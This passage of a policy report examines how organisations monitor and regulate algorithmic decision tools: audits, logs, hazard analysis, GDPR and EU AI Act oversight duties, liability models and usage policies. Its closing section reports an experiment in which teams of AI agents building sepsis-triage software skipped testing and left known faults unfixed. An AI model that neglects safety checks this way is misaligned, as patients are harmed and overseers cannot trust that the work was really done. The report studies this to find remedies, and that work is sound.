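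To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some staff to have the tool throughout and some never to have it, while others gain or lose it at randomly chosen times. This would help with the question the Polish colonoscopy study left open, since doctors who had just lost AI could be compared with doctors who had never used it, over the same months. The design needs a lot of staff, and Wang and Baiocchi accept that a small organisation may do better with a simple comparison. They also accept that someone would still have to interview staff to learn why a benefit had faded.

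### Logs of overrides and time

A log can record each output, the decision that followed and how long the file was open. Logging is inexpensive and covers every case. A median of one second per file shows that workers are not reading the files. A median of ten minutes is much weaker evidence that they are, because a worker may have left the file open while on the phone.

Logs also help explain a fall in accuracy. When a tool predicts kidney injuries that don't occur, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest checking how often doctors acted on the warnings. If they usually did, the tool may be preventing injuries, but if they ignored the warnings, the predictions were probably wrong.

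To learn how often the tool changes people's minds, an organisation needs more than the override rate. It can ask staff for a provisional decision before they see the output, though this takes a little more time per case. It can also record the output without showing it for some cases, and see how often staff reach the same answer unaided. Neither method shows whether the decision was right. If managers use these records to discipline people for overriding, staff will learn to agree with the tool.

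### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Overturn rates cover only the people who appealed, so an organisation that wants to know its error rate also has to review a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed. It doesn't need many for a rough estimate. If independent reviewers examine 300 unappealed refusals and find 39 wrongful, the estimate is 13%, with a margin of error from about 9% to 17%. If only 30 of those files belong to a minority group and 4 are wrongful, the rate for that group could be from about 5% to 30%. The organisation would have to sample extra files from small groups to compare their error rates.

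Reviewers should not see the score or the original decision, because either could sway them. They should also judge the case on what staff could have known at the time. A reviewer who learned that 90 of the first hospital's 100 low scorers had died might conclude that withdrawing treatment had been sensible.

Reviewers who check files against the rules can find decisions that broke them, but not harm caused by the rules themselves. Reviewers who applied Dutch law as the courts then read it would have approved many of the ruinous demands to repay childcare benefits. Sampling refusals also misses people who never received one. Patients just below the care programme's cut-off got no letter, so reviewers would have had to sample from everyone the tool had scored to include them.

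### Looking for hazards in advance

Safety engineers look for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm, before anything has gone wrong. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to unfair treatment. Analysts first map a process, including who does what and what information passes between them. They then ask how each step could treat someone unfairly and which later decision that would affect. They rate each hazard by impact and likelihood, so a high-impact hazard is a high risk if it is likely and a medium risk if it is rare. They also propose a change to the process.

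They tried it on hiring at two organisations, an international machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a school with about 150 staff at a Swiss public university. The analysts found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. Some involved AI. For example, if the school used a language model to write interview questions, candidates who had practised with the same model might have an advantage. Many hazards did not involve AI, such as choosing an internal candidate without comparing anyone else, or reading applications when tired.

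Two analysts worked separately before comparing notes, and their lists shared only 7 of the 15 hazards found at the manufacturer and 6 of the 14 found at the school. These overlaps allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. At the manufacturer, one analyst found 13 hazards, including 7 of the other's 9. If that analyst found the same share of all hazards, there are about 13 ÷ (7/9) = 17 in total, so about two remain unfound. The same calculation for the school gives two or three. Both estimates are probably too low, because the analysts worked from the same diagram and a hazard that one overlooks is often hard for the other to see. The school's human resources staff named another risk, in the informal and exceptional cases that the diagram left out, which they called the "messy world around these processes".

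Staff also corrected the analysts. The school rejected the claim that nobody oversaw its hiring, because a manager already had to approve each professorship. The manufacturer agreed that the layout of a CV could sway a reviewer but refused to impose a standard form, which it thought too impersonal. The study did not check whether any hazard had harmed a candidate or whether the risk ratings were reliable. An organisation can use the method to identify where harm might occur, but it still has to measure whether harm occurs there.

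In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose an even earlier check, before anyone builds the model. A team compares the performance the model would need to be useful and safe with the performance it could realistically reach. For example, moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail but not for a court transcript. They developed the check from 774 examples of AI use, 261 of which involved harm. It should stop projects that could never work. It is less suited to a tool like the care programme's, which predicted cost very well, unless the team first notices that patients need it to predict something other than cost.

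### Watching people use the tool

Some problems do not appear in logs or process diagrams. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) identifies 11 recurring problems. It draws on more than 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews at an English organisation that used machine learning in a programme to prevent falls among older people, as well as 22 earlier studies and five workshops with health and welfare staff.

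| Stage | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Inconsistent data | A hospital changes the sensitivity of a blood test |
| | Poor surroundings | Staff photograph eyes in a room that isn't dark enough |
| | Restricted data | Recording caste could expose the people a programme wants to reach |
| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Staff can see how a patient looks, and the tool can't |
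| | Mismatched objectives | A caseworker worries about danger now, and the tool predicts long-term risk |
| | Disconnected decisions | Nurses are too busy to print the report for the doctor |
| Acting on it | Too little causal information | Staff treat the factors behind a score as things to fix |
| | Conflicting values | Eye specialists and others disagree about the right to dissent |
| Throughout | Disrupted work | A sepsis tool replaces conversations between staff |
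| | Limited understanding | Radiologists can't tell why the tool disagrees with them |
| | Extra labour | Care workers have to collect and enter more data |

The data-gathering problems tend to make predictions less accurate, so ordinary monitoring has some chance of catching them. Most of the other problems can occur while every prediction is correct. A log would show that the software had produced the report, even though the doctor never received it. In the falls programme, staff tried to anticipate what help to recommend by looking at which factors had most influenced a person's score, but a service could not change those factors. If someone's score is high because of their age, a person still has to work out whether a handrail would help them.

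Reinmund and colleagues did not measure how common each problem is or how much harm it does. Observation is also expensive, and people may work more carefully when a researcher is in the room. Observation is most useful for deciding what to measure in a trial or record in a log.

### What developers test and what only the deployer can

Developers usually test a decision tool on stored data, with measures such as accuracy and the AUC. Makers of general-purpose language models also publish system cards, reports on the tests they ran before release. These cover, for example, what the model can do, whether it helps with dangerous requests, and how it behaves in simulated tasks. The tests can find serious faults before anyone gets hurt. But a simulated task doesn't include a particular insurer's payment rule, a caseworker with 40 files, or a claimant who doesn't have the money to wait for an appeal.

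Monitoring after release often has the same gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from US and European medicines regulators focused on whether predictions stay accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, does not require researchers to say how treatment prompted by a model might affect the model's later performance.

A developer could not have discovered the 20 extra deaths in the first invented hospital from the model alone. The hospital chose to withdraw treatment from low-scoring patients, and it holds the records of who received treatment before and after that decision, how often doctors made exceptions, and who survived. A vendor could analyse those records if the hospital shared them, and could compare many hospitals, which a single buyer can't do.

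Liu and colleagues note that public agencies often buy tools because they lack the data or staff to build their own. Such an agency is unlikely to have a statistician who can run a trial, so it may have to rely on the vendor's accuracy figures. Those figures come from other people's cases and decisions, and a tool's performance can vary widely from place to place.

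## Laws and organisational changes meant to prevent the harm

An organisation that cannot check a vendor's accuracy figures can still follow rules about how it uses the tool. The most common rule requires a person to review the output before anyone acts on it.

### Laws that require a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are needed for a contract, made with explicit consent or authorised by law.

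Because of the word "solely", an organisation can avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman credit after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

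The SCHUFA test depends on how an organisation uses a score, not on who formally makes the decision. It may not cover an output that influences only some decisions. Judges in Kentucky often departed from the recommendation, yet it changed many of their decisions. A European lender whose staff treated scores the same way could argue that it did not draw strongly on them.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

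Several US states have passed narrower laws for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed professional to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually. Texas forbids reviewers to let an automated system make a refusal, even in part. None of these laws would have helped Frances Walter, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. They also don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, as most large American employers do.

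These laws specify who must make the decision but set no minimum time for reviewing a file. If each review had to last ten minutes, the 3,000 denials a Cigna doctor could sign in an hour would take 500 hours. A minimum would therefore make careless refusals expensive, although it would also raise the cost of sound ones. There is no good evidence yet on whether any of the state laws has reduced wrongful refusals.

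### The AI Act's version of oversight

The EU AI Act requires more than the presence of a human. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

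*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act can protect people better than the GDPR's approach. Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a person to take part in each decision. A supervisor under Article 14 doesn't have to approve every case, but must be able to notice problems and intervene effectively.

The Act is weakest on working conditions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects the design and context that cause automation bias. A vendor can warn a caseworker about over-reliance, but only the employer can reduce a caseload of 40. Article 26 requires "necessary support" without defining it, and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator might decide that a target like NaviHealth's deprives staff of real authority, but neither article mentions targets.

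A more concrete requirement is that when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and migration. If each checker independently catches 60% of false matches, the two together catch 84% (1 − 0.4²), but they catch only 60% if the second checker trusts the first.

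None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, and the new dates became law on 27 July. For systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (National Law Review). For high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 (European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

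EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) points out that systems put on the market before the December 2027 deadline may escape the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch early and change little afterwards, even when monitoring finds a problem that the deployer needs fixed.

### Does human review only make bad tools acceptable?

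Green (2021), a scholar of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies nevertheless make governments feel safe adopting flawed tools. Vendors and agencies can then blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. The overseer's role is much like Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the law creates it.

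The bail judges' worse performance than the algorithm supports the first objection. So does an experiment in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in which seeing a score made people's decisions no more accurate and, in some conditions, more racially unequal. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him on a more ordinary problem, that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

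Green instead proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The best reply is that review fails mainly when organisations design it badly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate job, with assigned people, time, training and the power to intervene. They judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. They also divide the work into layers:

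- Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report.
- Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can change the model, the task or the organisation.
- Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

Systemic oversight matters a great deal for these harms. No doctor in the care programme could see from one patient's file that Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score, but someone comparing thousands of records could. Giving doctors a right to override scores would not have fixed the programme, though an overseer with the power to change what it predicted might have.

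There is also direct evidence that people can do the job. Allegheny's call workers and the social workers in the randomised child-protection trial both used a score well, helped by information the score didn't include.

This reply is weaker against Green's second objection than against the first. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. Nobody has yet tested their proposed framework against ordinary review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that research on overseers has focused on their attention and screens and overlooked how their work is designed. Until that changes, Green is right that an agency should have to show that its reviewers can catch errors before it relies on their review. It could start by planting known errors in a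 sample of cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Assessing a tool before launch

Impact assessments make an organisation think about the surrounding decision before anyone uses the tool. European Commission's *Article 27* requires the deployer to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they risk
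- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

This covers much more than a model test. An honest description of the process at Walter's insurer would have had to include the link between the predicted date and the end of payment. But the deployer only has to notify the regulator of the results, not get its approval.

Many deployers don't have to do the fundamental rights impact assessment described in the EU AI Act. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover a private company that screens job applicants for its own vacancies, although the Act lists hiring tools as high-risk.

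The July amendment also lets deployers refer to an existing data protection assessment where it covers the same points. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but EDRi worries that some deployers will skip the points it doesn't cover. Most organisations focus on data security in those assessments, and an action rule can harm people without breaching their privacy.

There is little evidence that assessments stop or change deployments. In Amsterdam, the official reviewers approved Smart Check, and the city ended it because of the results of a live pilot. New York City has had discouraging results with a related duty, which since 2023 has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because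 employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

A better test, which no one seems to have done, would be to compare similar agencies with and without a duty to assess, and count how often each changes its target, cut-off or staffing before launch.

### When liability changes how doctors use AI

Another approach is to hold someone legally responsible when a tool harms people. Since 2024 a US federal rule has barred healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through clinical algorithms. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule remains in force, though a 2025 executive order made cases based on unequal effects a low priority for agencies.

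*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how such a rule might change behaviour. A firm first chooses how accurate to make its tool for each of two groups of patients, and accuracy costs the firm more to achieve for the disadvantaged group. A physician then decides whether to consult the tool about each patient, for whom only one of two treatments is right. Each consultation earns the firm a fee, brings the physician a benefit *r* and costs the patient *c*. If the tool is less accurate for disadvantaged patients, the physician also bears an expected liability *ℓ* for following wrong advice about one of them.

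Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 to the patient, and the physician cares as much about her own gains and losses as about the patient's. Without the tool, she picks the treatment she thinks is more likely to be right, and the expected benefit is 100*q*, where *q* is her confidence in that treatment. A tool with accuracy *a* gives her 100*a* − *c* + *r* − (1 − *a*)*ℓ*, so she consults it whenever this is greater than 100*q*. A physician who cared only about the patient would ignore *r* and *ℓ*.

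The table applies the model to disadvantaged patients, using invented figures. The groups are equal in size, *c* is 5, *r* is 3, and accuracy costs the firm two and a half times as much for the disadvantaged group.

| Liability *ℓ* | Tool's accuracy (advantaged / disadvantaged) | Physician consults if her confidence is below | Best cut-off for the patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% / 68% | 66% | 63% | Overuse |
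| 18 | 95% / 71% | 64% | 66% | Underuse |
| 20 or more | 76% / 76% | 74% | 71% | Overuse |

With no liability, the physician's private benefit leads her to use the tool too often. When liability is set at 18, her fear of it outweighs that benefit, and she uses the tool too rarely for the patients the rule is supposed to protect. At 20, it is more profitable for the firm to make the tool equally accurate for everyone. That removes the liability, so she overuses the tool again. It also lowers accuracy for the advantaged group by 19 percentage points.

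A law that required only equal accuracy could leave both groups worse off. In a second invented case, there is no liability, *c* is 20, *r* is 15 and accuracy costs twice as much for the disadvantaged group. Without the requirement, the firm offers 80% accuracy for the advantaged group and 65% for the disadvantaged group. With it, the firm's most profitable choice is 70% for both. The average advantaged patient's loss, relative to having no AI, grows from 1.25 to 2.25, and the average disadvantaged patient's from 2 to 2.25. Disadvantaged patients lose more because the physician now consults the improved tool for 30% of them instead of 20%, and even at 70% accuracy a consultation gives them no net benefit.

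Both groups in this example would have been better off without the tool. When there is no liability in the model, an equal-accuracy rule can hurt disadvantaged patients only if physicians were already using the tool so freely that it did those patients more harm than good. The problem then is that physicians benefit privately from each use, so the obvious first step is to stop rewarding use. Luan and colleagues find that if using the tool leaves physicians worse off instead, the rule helps disadvantaged patients.

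The model isn't based on data about how real doctors respond. It leaves out malpractice claims and assumes that doctors know how accurate the tool is for each group. It also assumes that equal accuracy ends the liability, which is not part of the federal rule. The model is useful mainly as a warning to regulators to check how often doctors use a tool for each group, as well as how accurate it is. A doctor who consults AI less often for Black patients for fear of a discrimination claim may be discriminating against them.

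### What AI developers require of their customers

Developers of general-purpose models set conditions on high-stakes uses in their usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including insurance, employment and essential government services. Google's policy had a similar rule that also listed social welfare. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review outputs in areas such as insurance and hiring, and required customers to disclose that they were using AI. But Anthropic limited these requirements to outputs that reach consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. It is unclear whether the requirements would cover a summary that only an insurer's staff read before refusing a claim.

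Developers can monitor traffic for misuse and suspend customers who break the rules. Monitoring is better at detecting requests to write malware than at detecting a customer's failure to have a person review the model's recommendations. A developer may see its model recommend refusing a claim, but it can't see whether a doctor then spent ten minutes on the file or one second. The enforcement that developers publicise mostly concerns hacking, fraud and influence campaigns, and there are no public figures on how often they have suspended an insurer or employer for leaving out human review.

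These policies also don't apply to most of the tools discussed so far. COMPAS, nH Predict and the care programme's score are specialised products that organisations can use without a chatbot company's permission. Developers can't monitor customers who run open-weight models on their own computers, either.

### Changing the organisation

The idea of redesigning work and technology together goes back to British coal mines after the Second World War. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf describe how a mine owner installed large new machines that should have raised output per worker. The miners had worked in small teams, paid by the weight of coal they dug, and the machines broke up those teams. Discontent and slowdowns then cancelled the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the teams as one system. Chen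 and Metcalf argue from this case that developers and deployers should be accountable for both whether a tool works and how it fits into an organisation.

The main proposals for AI have much less evidence behind them than the attention they get would suggest.

| Change | Cause it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop judging staff by how closely they match the output | Targets like NaviHealth's | Untested |
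| Require equal paperwork for accepting and rejecting | Override rules like the Home Office's | Untested |
| Review refusals automatically | People who cannot appeal | Partial: physicians in Texas's Medicare pilot reversed many first results |
| Give affected people a say | Goals chosen without them | One case: Amsterdam's council changed the model's inputs |
| Keep the option not to deploy | Tools that cannot do the job | Amsterdam and Chicago stopped theirs, with little data on who benefited |

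Ending targets for how many cases staff get through is probably the cheapest change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". The EU's platform work rules already forbid companies from punishing the staff who override their systems. An insurer would still need a way to notice a case manager who approves everything, and could have a second clinician check a sample of that person's files.

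Automatic review of refusals would most help people who never appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 refusals, of which 130 are wrongful. If patients appeal 18% of the wrongful ones and always win, about 23 get their care. If an independent clinician checks all 1,000 and catches 80% of the errors, 104 patients get their care. The clinician will also wrongly reverse some of the 870 sound refusals, and an error rate of 5% would add about 44 approvals that the insurer should not have paid for. At 30 minutes a file, the reviews would take 500 hours. An insurer could reduce that by checking only expensive or urgent refusals, provided it doesn't pay the clinician according to the result.

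Giving affected people a say is harder to arrange, partly because people easily confuse consultation with influence, as happened in Amsterdam. Green's proposal would give the public a veto, but this might block useful tools, and a majority could still approve a system that burdens a small group of benefit claimants.

Amsterdam's return to its caseworkers showed that declining to deploy a tool does not by itself make decisions fair. The option to decline matters most before an organisation has signed a contract and moved its staff, because an organisation that abandons the tool after that has to pay for it and then pay again to replace it.

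### Naming one agent responsible for safety

Some organisations now give work to teams of AI agents, each with its own role, and these teams can have organisational problems of their own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose which requirement to miss. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of those 28. Even if the software treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27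 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 a patient.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for two other recent models, and 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. Because its ranking changed so much between tasks, a good result on one was a poor guide to results on the other.

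Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data. When they discovered that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their assigned part. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the recommender task, the results clearly supported the same explanation for only one model.

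The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams close to single-agent results in nearly every case. Naming a safety lead alone often helped, but less consistently. A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis task with two of the models but was unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility did not reliably help either.

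That last result is consistent with the weaknesses of human review elsewhere. NaviHealth's coordinators, physicians and managers each handled part of a decision, and each could assume that another had checked whether the patient could safely leave. But the experiment included no human staff, and the agents could not lose their jobs. It also tested only models from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

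The safety score counts only the sepsis cases a team missed, so software that treated every patient would score 100%. A safety lead who pushes a team to treat more patients may not find the best balance between missed cases and needless treatment. A hospital would still have to decide how many needless treatments it will accept to catch one more case, and give the safety lead that figure.
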